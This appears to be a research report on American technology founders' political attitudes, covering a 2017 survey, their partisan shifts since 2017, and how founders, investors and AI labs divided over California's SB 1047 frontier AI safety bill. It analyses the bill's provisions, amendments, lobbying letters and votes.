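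The result supports selection, in which people who already like markets are drawn to the technology industry and do not merely come to like markets by working in it, but only as a partial explanation. On the full scale of opposition to regulation, biology students averaged 0.38, computer science students 0.46 and founders 0.60, so the computer science students were only about a third of the way from the biology students to the founders. They were even closer to the biology students on private-sector unions, which 26% of them wanted to have less influence, compared with 20% of biology students and 76% of founders.

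Broockman and colleagues expected this pattern, because undergraduates have little direct experience of unions. The pattern suggests that much of founders' hostility to labour regulation develops later, perhaps when they begin to employ people. Alternatively, the few students who go on to found companies may have differed from their classmates from the start. A survey of a whole class cannot distinguish between these explanations, since most computer science graduates never become founders. Lecturers and friends in the department may also have influenced the students, who had already chosen their subject.

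Expected income could also explain the students' views. Broockman told Gelfand that the differences are present before people have founded companies "or thought about stock options", but a computer science student at Stanford in 2018 would almost certainly have thought about them. In the article, he and his colleagues accept that the students may have been anticipating their future interests, but argue that this would not explain why they supported taxing the wealthy, when many of them were likely to become wealthy, or why they accepted the florists' prices.

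The reply about florists is fairly convincing, but the one about taxes is less so. Founders pay high taxes only after they succeed, whereas a regulation can stop a company from getting started, so an ambitious student could sensibly worry more about regulation. To separate conviction from ambition, researchers would have to follow students for years, including those who never start a company, and see whose opinions change. Broockman and colleagues say that their surveys cannot definitively establish what causes founders' views.

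### Do economic attitudes carry over to AI safety?

Founders could sincerely believe in free markets and still not oppose frontier AI safety rules. The survey did not cover catastrophic risk, and founders supported regulating drones, self-driving cars and internet companies' data more than the survey's reputation would suggest. Based on the regression figures, they averaged about 0.35 on these three questions, where 0.5 means leaving regulation as it was and lower scores mean more regulation. Founders therefore asked for more regulation of these products more often than for less. Their high overall score for opposition to regulation must come from other questions, such as those on firing and taxis.

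This seems to conflict with the industry-sponsored poll in which most founders wanted the government to err on the side of innovation with self-driving cars. But founders had to choose between caution and speed in that poll, and a founder could prefer speed and still want somewhat more regulation than existed in 2017.

The answers on pharmaceuticals may be more relevant to AI, because US drug companies need government approval before selling a new medicine, and some bills would require something similar for AI models. Founders leaned towards rejecting the claim that regulation of the pharmaceutical industry does more harm than good, averaging 2.24, below the scale's midpoint of 2.5. They leaned the same way on finance, where one firm's failure can hurt people who never dealt with it, but the other way on technology. A founder's position on AI rules may therefore depend on whether AI seems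 more like ordinary software or more like a drug. The comparison is loose, since founders asked about "the pharmaceutical industry" may have been thinking of high prices rather than safety.

Founders also don't seem to object to every restriction on dangerous products, since 82% favoured gun control. But gun control is one of the issues that most clearly divide the American parties, and most founders were Democrats, so their support may reflect their party. The question was also about who may own guns, which makes it weak evidence of their views on rules for manufacturers. Few technology founders have money at stake in gun control.

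Members of the general public who dislike regulation in the abstract often support particular safety rules. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of Government Regulation* (2012), 52% of Americans said that government regulation of business usually does more harm than good, yet there was broad support for keeping or strengthening food safety and environmental rules. Similarly, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 72.9% of people who thought current regulation too strict still supported legal requirements for AI, compared with 93.4% of those who thought it not strict enough.

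Recent surveys have also found that left-right ideology is a poor guide to opinions on AI rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States. People who saw AI as risky were more likely to want it regulated, but political ideology made no clear difference. In Britain, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, found that laws and regulations would make 76% of people with left-wing economic views more comfortable with AI, and 70% of those with right-wing views. If founders resemble the public in this respect, their positions on regulation should depend more on how dangerous they think AI is than on their opinion of markets.

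These findings may not apply to founders. Lundgren and Tallberg pooled seven countries, which could hide a stronger effect of ideology in the United States. Sippy and colleagues cite American research in which conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed government oversight of it. *What governs attitudes towards AI* lists individualism among the values that shape attitudes to AI, and reports that experts supported using AI more than the public did, but did not support regulating it more. In the seven-country survey, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs were less inclined than others to put safety ahead of innovation, although they had a stronger preference for regulation by governments rather than technology companies. None of these samples consisted of founders, and the seven-country survey asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not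 about losing control of a frontier model.

Economic attitudes might influence founders' views on AI regulation indirectly, through their low opinion of government. Someone can accept that an AI company may endanger people who never chose to deal with it, and still doubt that officials can judge which models are safe. That doubt would be a strong reason to oppose a licensing office, but a much weaker reason to oppose requiring companies to publish a safety plan or hire a private auditor. This is conjecture, because the founders were asked about social programmes, but it would explain how the same person could support one AI rule and oppose another.

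Given the 2017 results, it is unsafe to assume that a founder who opposes an AI rule is only protecting a business. The results do not show how many founders would oppose such a rule, or what founders do when their beliefs conflict with their industry's interests, a question Broockman and colleagues leave to future research. The nearest case in the survey is founders' support for taxes on people like themselves, but respondents lose nothing by supporting a tax in a questionnaire, while a founder who lobbies on an AI bill may have a company at stake.

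## Have founders' politics changed since 2017?

Several of the best-known founders and investors in American technology moved towards the Republicans between 2020 and 2024, but there is little sign that founders as a group did the same. No survey appears to have repeated the 2017 questions, so nobody knows whether most founders still want to tax the rich and weaken unions. Most of the available evidence is about other groups, such as billionaire donors and Silicon Valley voters.

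### The famous names

Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal and Palantir, caused a stir in 2016 by speaking for Trump at the Republican convention. According to *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump* (Mathews, 2024), the investors Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Shaun Maguire all supported Hillary Clinton that year. By July 2024 all three were backing Trump. Sacks had hosted a fundraiser that reportedly brought in $12 million, and Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had endorsed Trump on behalf of their venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Elon Musk had also endorsed him.

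Some of them changed sides gradually. The Hill (2024) reports that Maguire was still donating to Democrats in lower-level races in 2020. Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser who later gave $1 million to Trump's campaign, donated to several Democratic presidential candidates in 2020 and began giving to Republicans in late 2021. Andreessen had already left the Democrats once. In a Hoover Institution interview, he listed the Democrats he had supported for president, but also mentioned "a brief detour" to the Republican Mitt Romney.

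Other well-known figures kept supporting Democrats. Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, said he was giving $7 million to a group supporting Kamala Harris, and the investor Ron Conway endorsed her. Before Joe Biden withdrew from the race, eight of his campaign's top 20 contributors came from Silicon Valley, according to a Yahoo report cited in The New York Review of Books. Anna Massoglia of OpenSecrets, which tracks political donations, told CBS News that the big technology companies were not switching sides, but that a conservative faction was becoming more active. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*, wrote that stories about the industry's turn to the right "exaggerate enormously", though he also expected Democrats to keep losing support unless they changed course. Most of the well-known people who had moved right were working as investors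 by then, so they are weak evidence about people who run companies.

### Donations, votes and party registration

Billionaires from technology and finance gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020, but about $509 million more to Republicans in 2024, according to The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025). These figures include fund managers as well as technology founders. Musk alone spent $294 million on helping Republicans in 2024. If the $509 million includes his money, as it seems to, the other billionaires together favoured Republicans by about $215 million.

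Most donations from the industry's workforce went to Democrats. OpenSecrets figures in the Los Angeles Times (2024) show that people in communications and electronics, a sector that includes technology companies, had given $18.1 million to Biden's side and $1.4 million to Trump's by May 2024, before the July endorsements. Over the whole election cycle, about 80% of the sector's donations still went to Democrats, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025). The Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* reports that workers at Meta, Alphabet and Apple also overwhelmingly backed Democrats.

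By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's employees had made 302 political donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI's had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Anthropic's employees seemed to favour candidates who wanted stricter AI rules, such as the Democrats Alex Bores and Scott Wiener.

None of these sources separates founders, investors and employees consistently from 2020 to 2026. Fortune (2024) examined federal records since 2020 person by person, but only for the most prominent figures, so it doesn't cover ordinary founders either.

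Election results in Silicon Valley and San Francisco shifted modestly towards Trump in 2024, but founders are such a tiny fraction of voters there that even a complete reversal among them would hardly affect the totals. Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted for Harris by 68% to 28%. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reports that this was an 8-point swing towards Trump, the same as in California as a whole. Business Insider reports that the Democratic share in the county was 73.1% in 2016 and 72.6% in 2020. In San Francisco, Trump's share rose from 9.3% in 2016 to 15.3% in an early count in 2024. The director of Santa Clara County's Republican Party told Riccardi that few of its new members came from the technology industry.

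The closest measure of founders' politics as a group comes from voter rolls. Kovács and Sels (2025), in *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams*, matched founders listed on Crunchbase with registration records from July 2023. Among about 2,300 founders of companies started since 2015, 68% had registered as Democrats and 32% as Republicans. In the 2017 survey, Democrats made up 81% of the founders who identified with either main party. The two groups are too different to treat the 13-point gap as a decline. Kovács and Sels studied younger companies and included only those with at least two founders, all of them registered as Democrats or Republicans. They could match only 30% of founders to a single voter record. Some founders may also identify as Democrats without being registered as Democrats.

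Their figure for changes of party is more useful. Only 8% of the founders in their data had switched between the two parties since 2015, within the 6–9% they cite for Americans in general. They don't report how many moved in each direction, and people can vote for another party without changing their registration. Still, if large numbers of founders had turned Republican in Biden's first two and a half years, more of them should have re-registered. The records end too early to show any change in 2024.

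### Voice and exit

In November 2023, before most of the endorsements, Malhotra used an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman to ask what the industry might do. People unhappy with an organisation can try to change it from within, which Hirschman called voice, or leave, which he called exit. In Malhotra's account, technology leaders used voice under Barack Obama by supporting the Democrats while pressing them to regulate less, and the administration was fairly lax with the industry.

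Malhotra compares this with the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of labour unions that helped turn the Democratic Party towards civil rights when it had segregationist leaders. The unions agreed with Democrats on labour, so they could press them on race from inside the coalition. Technology leaders likewise agreed with Democrats on a lot and had one large disagreement with them. But after 2016, Democrats increasingly blamed technology companies for misinformation and foreign interference in elections, and the Biden administration sued Google. If technology leaders were also moving right on other issues, they would have less in common with the party they were trying to change.

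Malhotra calls that last step "my conjecture". As examples, he says that many technology leaders spoke out against lockdowns and vaccine mandates, some resisted the new emphasis on racial equity after the murder of George Floyd, and many disliked the left's attempts to limit free speech. He also suggests that people who see themselves as countercultural rebels now fight the left because it dominates culture. Neither idea has been tested. In June 2024 he told The Hill, without that caveat, that prominent investors and founders had taken "a right-wing turn since around 2020". The donation records support this claim about prominent people.

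Malhotra expected the industry to fit badly in either party, to work from outside both, and possibly to lose influence. The industry did not lose influence, at least at first. By early 2025 a former venture capitalist was vice president and Sacks was advising the White House on AI and cryptocurrency. The prediction about working from outside has been more accurate. According to the Brennan Center, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $7 million to a pro-Trump group in the 2024 elections and $70 million to cryptocurrency super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Their spending suggests that they cared more about one policy than about either party.

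### Antitrust, cryptocurrency and taxes

Investors in a start-up usually get their money back when it lists on the stock market or a larger company buys it. Under Biden, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, challenged several large purchases, including Adobe's abandoned $20 billion deal for the design start-up Figma. Smith points out that such challenges can hurt the small companies that antitrust law is supposed to help, because selling to a much larger company is the easiest route to moderate success.

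City Journal's *Tech for Trump*, an essay sympathetic to the shift, reports that 2023 had the fewest sales and listings of venture-backed companies in a decade. It attributes this partly to rising interest rates, which had made risky investments less attractive. Antitrust was also an odd reason to choose Trump, because the government had brought its first major cases against Google and Facebook during his first term, and his running mate, JD Vance, admired Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission.

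Cryptocurrency is a better explanation for the donations. Gary Gensler, Biden's head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took action against cryptocurrency companies for breaking rules that they said he refused to clarify. Smith argues that the value of a currency such as Bitcoin depends on how many people adopt it, so friendly or hostile regulation directly changes its owners' wealth. Andreessen Horowitz had invested heavily in the industry, which gave it a financial motive that founders with no stake in cryptocurrency didn't have.

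Biden's proposed tax on unrealised gains (increases in the value of unsold assets) would have applied to people worth more than $100 million. Fortune (2024) reports Andreessen's objection that a founder could pass the threshold on paper when investors put a higher value on the company, but would owe the tax in cash and so have to keep selling shares. Andreessen said that start-ups would become "completely implausible" and that venture capital would end. That was an exaggeration, since Biden's Treasury proposed letting people whose wealth was mostly in private companies postpone the tax on those shares for an extra charge. Few founders would have reached the threshold anyway, though Andreessen expected later governments to lower it.

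Founders who oppose this tax may still support redistribution. The 2017 survey asked about taxes on high incomes, and a person can support those while objecting to a tax on gains that might disappear the following year.

### Cultural conflict

Van Jones, a television host who served in the Obama administration, thinks executives felt trapped between a "bottom-up woke movement" of activist employees and a "top-down regulatory motion" from hostile regulators, as Harvard Magazine's *Why Is Silicon Valley Turning Conservative?* reports. Andreessen dates the trouble to about 2013, when he thinks graduates of top universities began arriving at work convinced that capitalism and technology were evil. The Transnational Institute's critical essay *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* quotes him at length. Smith adds hostile press coverage, clumsy diversity programmes and the fear of public shaming. The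 complaints about employees come mainly from people at the top of large companies, and may not matter much to a founder with ten staff.

In City Journal's account of the cultural shift, technologists still disagreed with Republicans about same-sex marriage and abortion, but these questions had become less pressing than crime, school closures and affirmative action. Since people tend to vote on the issues that seem most urgent, a founder could have given the same answers as in 2017 and still switched parties. The argument is weaker on abortion, because the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022. In a survey by VCs for Kamala, 97% of the investors who answered said this was a mistake, although all of them had already pledged to support Harris.

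Some of the apparent change may also have been people revealing views they already held. City Journal describes a chain reaction in which each public endorsement of Trump made the next one less embarrassing. Smith mentions self-interest as another motive, since Trump was the favourite to win and businesspeople gain from being on good terms with a president. That motive makes gestures from company heads especially hard to interpret. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta began praising Trump after Trump had threatened to imprison him, Riccardi reports, and later gave $1 million to the inauguration fund.

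### Biden's AI policy, as Andreessen and Horowitz describe it

In *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast released on 16 July 2024, Horowitz and Andreessen compared the candidates' policies on AI, cryptocurrency and taxes before endorsing Trump. They spoke for "Little Tech", their name for start-ups. They warned that arbitrary decisions by Biden's officials could crush these companies and send the United States into decline (Fortune, *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, 2024).

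Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. California later adopted the same threshold. The order did not limit the number of operations, although the podcast's list of topics, which FinTech Weekly reproduces, describes an executive order "limiting math operations in AI". Smith called the reporting requirements cumbersome and doubted that they made AI much safer. A start-up that trained nothing above the threshold had nothing to report under this rule, though City Journal relayed the complaint that only the largest companies could afford to comply with the order. It was more reasonable to worry that a reporting threshold might later become a limit.

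Andreessen made a more serious accusation after the election, in an interview with The Free Press. He said Biden's officials had told him and Horowitz in spring 2024 not to fund AI start-ups, because the government meant to let two or three large companies develop the technology under its control. If officials did say this, an investor in start-ups would have had good reason to oppose Biden. But the executive order contained no such plan, and the claim rests on the two investors' recollection of private meetings.

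The Republican platform offered a clear alternative, promising AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. But dislike of AI regulation cannot explain who switched, because some of Harris's supporters in the industry shared it. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, wanted rules to focus for the time being on uses of AI more than on the underlying models, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Exclusive-Silicon Valley backers want Harris to prioritize abortion rights, pro-tech policies* (2024). Harris's backers also wanted it to be easier for larger companies to buy start-ups. They had much the same complaints about regulation as Trump's backers but gave more weight to other issues.

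### An old disagreement becomes visible

Nadia Asparouhova, who wrote the American Affairs essay on the Californian Ideology, disputes that the technology industry has shifted to the right. She argues that it never fully agreed with the Democrats, even under Obama, and cites the 2017 survey's results on unions and dismissals as proof. On her account, the disagreement mattered little while Democrats admired the industry, but became visible when the public turned against technology. She traces that turn from protests in 2013 against the private buses that carried Google's staff to work, through the 2016 election, to Facebook's privacy scandal in 2018.

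Asparouhova also argues that "tech" split in those years from a single political group into several movements. These include effective altruists, who try to do good by careful calculation; the abundance movement, which wants government to build more housing and energy; American dynamism, which promotes defence and manufacturing; and the New Right, which puts family and nation first. They disagree about immigration, tariffs, research funding and whether existing institutions basically work. The technologists in Trump's White House represent only one faction.

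The 2017 survey supports Asparouhova's account of the disagreement over regulation, but most founders had still preferred Clinton to Trump, so something else must have changed for those whose politics later shifted. Her list of movements came from a discussion among a small group of people in technology media, policy and philanthropy on the eve of the 2024 election. Nobody has counted how many founders belong to each movement, and many may belong to none. Still, the list helps explain why people with similar views on taxes and unions can take opposing positions on AI.

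### Since Trump's return to office

The alliance with Trump soon came under strain. Asparouhova noted in 2025 that several factions had openly rejected many of the new administration's actions. Musk, who had led the administration's campaign to shrink the federal government, quarrelled publicly with Trump that June over a tax and spending bill. He also said he would cut back his political donations, but Fortune (2026) reports that he soon resumed giving, including to the re-election campaign of Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas. Sam Altman left one party without joining the other, and described himself in July 2025 as "politically homeless", according to Fortune (2025).

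The largest donors have stayed in politics. When the Latin Times compared the main donors, Musk had disclosed $85 million for the 2026 midterm elections, and Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given more than $115 million, the most of any known donor bloc. Andreessen also joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that under Trump, he went from believing in free markets to supporting government-backed technology and economic nationalism. That change would fit poorly with the views of most founders in 2017, who wanted free trade and more immigration, but no survey has asked founders what they think of it.

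No evidence shows a general break between technology leaders and the administration. By then, party loyalty was a poor predictor of who worked together on AI. Conway had supported Harris, and Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir founder, had backed a pro-Trump super PAC, but both were supporting Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by major figures in the AI industry.

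## How did founders and investors divide over SB 1047?

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. Neither party loyalty nor the bill's direct cost determined which founders and investors supported it. Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz all endorsed Trump that July, but Musk supported the bill and Andreessen and Horowitz's venture firm campaigned against it. Start-ups that would have had no duties under the bill also took both sides.

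### What the bill required

The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and computing power costing more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data), if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

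The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

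Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down promptly, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would also have had to follow the plan, publish a redacted copy, and test the model before release. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

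From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. A senior executive would also have sent the attorney general an annual statement about the model's remaining risks, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Employees could have taken concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even about a model too small to fall under the rest of the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that the large technology companies, which objected at length to the testing rules, said little about this whistleblower protection.

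The attorney general could have sued a developer for damages or asked a court for an injunction. A violation that harmed people or property, or imminently threatened public safety, could also have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan and how closely it had followed the plan.

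### Three companies under the bill

Suppose 10^26 operations cost $75 million. A lab that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations spends $150 million, so it passes both thresholds and has all the duties above. Its maximum penalty is $15 million for a first violation that causes harm and $45 million for a later one, on top of any damages. A competitor that uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations spends $90 million, so it has no duties, although its model may be nearly as capable.

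A start-up then fine-tunes a copy of the lab's model for medical records, using 10^24 operations at a cost of $750,000. The bill would have treated the start-up as a developer only if it had done 30 times as much fine-tuning, at a cost of $22.5 million. The lab would still have had to consider in its safety plan what could go wrong when others modified its model. It is unclear how far the lab would have been responsible for the start-up's version. Read literally, the final text counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting mistake.

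A second start-up pays to use the lab's model through an interface and builds a travel assistant on it. Because it doesn't train any models, it is not a developer under the bill and doesn't have to write a safety plan. It could still suffer if the lab raised its prices or a court ordered the model shut down.

A small company could have had duties under the bill in other ways. The whistleblower rules would have bound developers' contractors, and operators of very large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

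### How the bill changed in the summer of 2024

Many of the opponents' letters were about a stricter version of the bill than the one that reached Newsom. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. By the start of July, Wiener had added the $100 million condition to exempt start-ups, and an Assembly committee had recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers. The largest changes came in August, after Anthropic sent the Assembly a long list of requests.

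| Provision | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; a nine-member board approves rules and guidance from an existing agency |
| Executive's statement on risks | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Standard for safety plans | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | Covered only if the fine-tuning also costs over $10 million |
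| Shutdown | All covered models, and derivatives under the developer's control | Only models under the developer's control |
| Penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat, though injunctions could come earlier |

Wiener accepted only some of the changes Anthropic wanted. The final bill kept the identity checks on customers of computing clusters, the whistleblower rules for contractors and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had asked to extend to 15 days, the period later used in SB 53.

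### The letters against the bill

In June, Y Combinator sent the first prominent letter from founders, signed by about 140 AI start-ups, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz followed on 2 August with a detailed legal letter from its chief lawyer. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024), which represents investors, and Engine (2024), which lobbies for start-ups, both sent letters on 6 August.

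Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, complained in the firm's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* that founders and investors felt "blindsided". Many founders may well have heard of the bill only that spring, but Wiener had published an outline in September 2023 and asked Y Combinator for its opinion that year.

Most opponents wanted government to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models. Daniel Jeffries, who runs the start-up Kentauros AI, said in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) that he would rather discuss autonomous weapons, self-driving cars or voice cloning for fraud. He also disliked the idea of a small, unelected board applying vague standards. These objections seem to reflect doubts about government's competence more than a calculation of costs.

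### Would the bill have reached start-ups?

a16z (2024) claimed that the training costs of even early-stage AI start-ups "routinely exceed" $100 million. As evidence, the firm's lawyer cited start-ups that had raised more than that from investors. But a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on computing power for one model, which is what the bill counted. The firm did have a direct interest, since it had funded several companies with that much money for training. Wiener's reply that the bill covered only large labs, "not startups", was also too simple, because a company's age made no difference once its model passed the thresholds.

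The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But it misread the bill, which applied that threshold to fine-tuning and covered models trained from scratch only if they used more than 10^26 operations. Simon Last, a founder of the software company Notion, wrote in August that no released model had reached that level.

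A more reasonable worry was that officials might change the thresholds. From 2027 a state agency could have raised or lowered the number of training operations, and Engine pointed out that it might lower the number as smaller models became more capable. The $100 million condition would have limited the effect of such a change, because under the final text the agency could only adjust it for inflation. As computing becomes cheaper, a model of a given size is less likely to cost that much to train, so the bill would have reached more start-ups mainly if they began to spend much more on training.

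Engine put more weight on indirect harm, arguing that if the bill discouraged developers, start-ups might pay more for models and have fewer free ones to adapt. That argument is consistent with the bill's text, but Engine gave no estimate of the effect's size.

### Criminal penalties

Y Combinator warned that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", The Markup reports. The warning was based on a clause requiring executives to certify their statements under penalty of perjury. Wiener correctly answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, and that an honest mistake about what a model might do would not qualify. Y Combinator's claim was false even under the bill's June text.

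Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument from the same clause. Executives would have had to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, which nobody knows how to measure well. The firm expected lawyers to advise listing every conceivable danger, making the statements longer and less informative. That result was plausible, but executives were very unlikely to go to prison for a poor forecast, because a prosecutor would still have needed to prove that they knew a statement was false.

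The August amendments removed the clause on criminal penalties. When NVCA (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on 12 September, it no longer mentioned these penalties but still objected to compliance costs, liability and inconsistent state rules, so its opposition evidently did not depend on the threat of prison.

### Vague language

According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the Y Combinator letter called the bill's wording "fodder for judges" and suggested that courts might apply it to search engines and other ordinary software. Andreessen Horowitz also complained that the definition of artificial intelligence relied on undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments". Wiener replied that the thresholds would exclude such software however broad the definition was. His answer is persuasive, since training ordinary programs does not take $100 million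 of computing power.

The duties were much less precise. The final text required "reasonable care" and "appropriate" protections. It did not say how many deaths counted as "mass casualties", and it also covered other grave harms of "comparable severity". Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, argued in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that even leading researchers disagree about which protections would be appropriate.

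Courts decide what counts as reasonable care in many other fields, where they can usually compare a defendant's conduct with established practice. Frontier AI had little established practice in 2024. Under the final text, courts would have compared a developer's plan with those of companies making similarly powerful models, and this comparison would have become more useful as more companies published plans. The few labs covered by the bill could therefore fairly call the standard vague, but its vagueness posed little direct risk to other founders.

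### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which founders often call open source, have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Y Combinator argued that the shutdown rule could effectively ban releasing these models, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener said the rule applied only to models under the developer's control and that this had always been his intent.

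The July text supported the opponents on this point. As Andreessen Horowitz noticed, the words about control applied to derivatives but not to the original covered model. The August amendments corrected this. On 16 August, Last wrote that critics who repeated the objection were "misleading their readers", which was unfair to people who had read the earlier version carefully.

Even after the amendments, the bill forbade releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative of it, would cause critical harm. People who download a model can train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back. A company whose model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon might therefore have been able to offer it through a monitored interface, but probably not to publish its parameters. Supporters would regard this restriction as the purpose of the bill,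 but for Meta, which published the parameters of its Llama models, it meant possible responsibility for what other people did with them.

The bill would still have allowed developers to release powerful open-weight models that passed their tests. Its effect on start-ups would have depended on how many developers considered the remaining legal risk too high. Before the bill was vetoed, Ion Stoica, a founder of the software company Databricks and a professor at Berkeley, predicted in The Markup that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if it passed.

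### Leaving California

Y Combinator said the bill would encourage developers to move because companies elsewhere would escape it. Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. Andreessen Horowitz answered, correctly, that the bill's wording contained no such condition. The final text defined a developer by what it trained and did not mention doing business in California.

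It is unclear how courts would have interpreted this omission. As the firm pointed out, they generally presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so the bill might not have covered a company training models in Texas. A court might instead have held that offering the finished model to Californians was enough for the bill to apply. The firm also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, but that argument is weaker if developers could escape the burden by moving.

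Neither side had strong evidence about whether the bill would drive companies out of California. Andreessen Horowitz cited the state's ninth place for new technology businesses in 2023 and the departures of well-known companies, but these came before the bill and had many possible causes. Wiener recalled similar predictions about the state's 2018 privacy law and said that companies had stayed. The privacy law is only loosely comparable, but it shows that such warnings can be wrong. Most start-ups would have had little reason to move, because the bill would have imposed no duties on them.

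### Founders who supported the bill

Notion builds its product on other companies' models, like many of the start-ups whose founders opposed the bill. In a letter to California's leaders, Notion (2024) said that it "would not face any new burdens" and did not expect rules on its suppliers to hurt it indirectly. Notion's Last, who signed the letter, argued that a company like his cannot make another company's model safe. He also feared that one disaster would destroy public trust in AI products and lead to much harsher laws.

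Last also answered the argument that government should punish misuse instead of regulating models. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that federal law already forbids building biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks. Last compared this to opposing background checks on gun buyers because murder is already illegal. His point was that punishment comes too late to prevent a catastrophe and may not deter the person who causes it.

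Anthropic (2024) gave a related reason for making developers share responsibility. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, no court would blame the manufacturer, because it could not have prevented the attack. But developers can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought they had a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, which users can retrain, than for models that stay under their developer's control.

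Musk endorsed the bill, although it might have covered the large models that his own company, xAI, was training. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supported it too. Goldman reports that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, had funded some of the organisations behind it. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, dismissed those groups as effective altruists with the remark "EA just doing EA things".

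### The frontier AI labs

The companies most likely to fall under the bill also disagreed. Dario Amodei said in June that such legislation was premature because the industry should first agree on its own safety policies. On 23 July Anthropic told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written but would if Wiener made all the changes it requested.

Anthropic wanted the state to make AI developers publish a safety plan and to punish them for lying about it, but to let them decide what the plan contained. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor plan had contributed to it. The company argued that if officials dictated the plan's contents, they might impose methods that turned out not to work. It had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product.

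After the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Amodei, who signed the letter, still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred and that audits might focus on the wrong things. He thought companies like his could manage the burden. He also thought the bill's supporters had provoked much of the opposition by paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

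OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that the federal government should regulate AI and that California's bill would create legal uncertainty, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. That view was compatible with wanting strict rules, and OpenAI had publicly advocated licences for powerful models the year before. But Congress had passed no such law and showed no sign of doing so soon, so in practice OpenAI was asking California to abandon the only bill close to passing.

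Google and Meta also wrote to lawmakers to oppose the bill. Google warned that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Andreessen Horowitz had predicted that the bill would benefit large companies, which can afford "armies of lawyers". But most of the large companies did not see it as an advantage, which counts against regulatory capture as an explanation for this bill.

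### The votes and the veto

The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments had made the bill less strict. The lobbying campaign may explain this, but the totals alone don't show why senators changed their votes.

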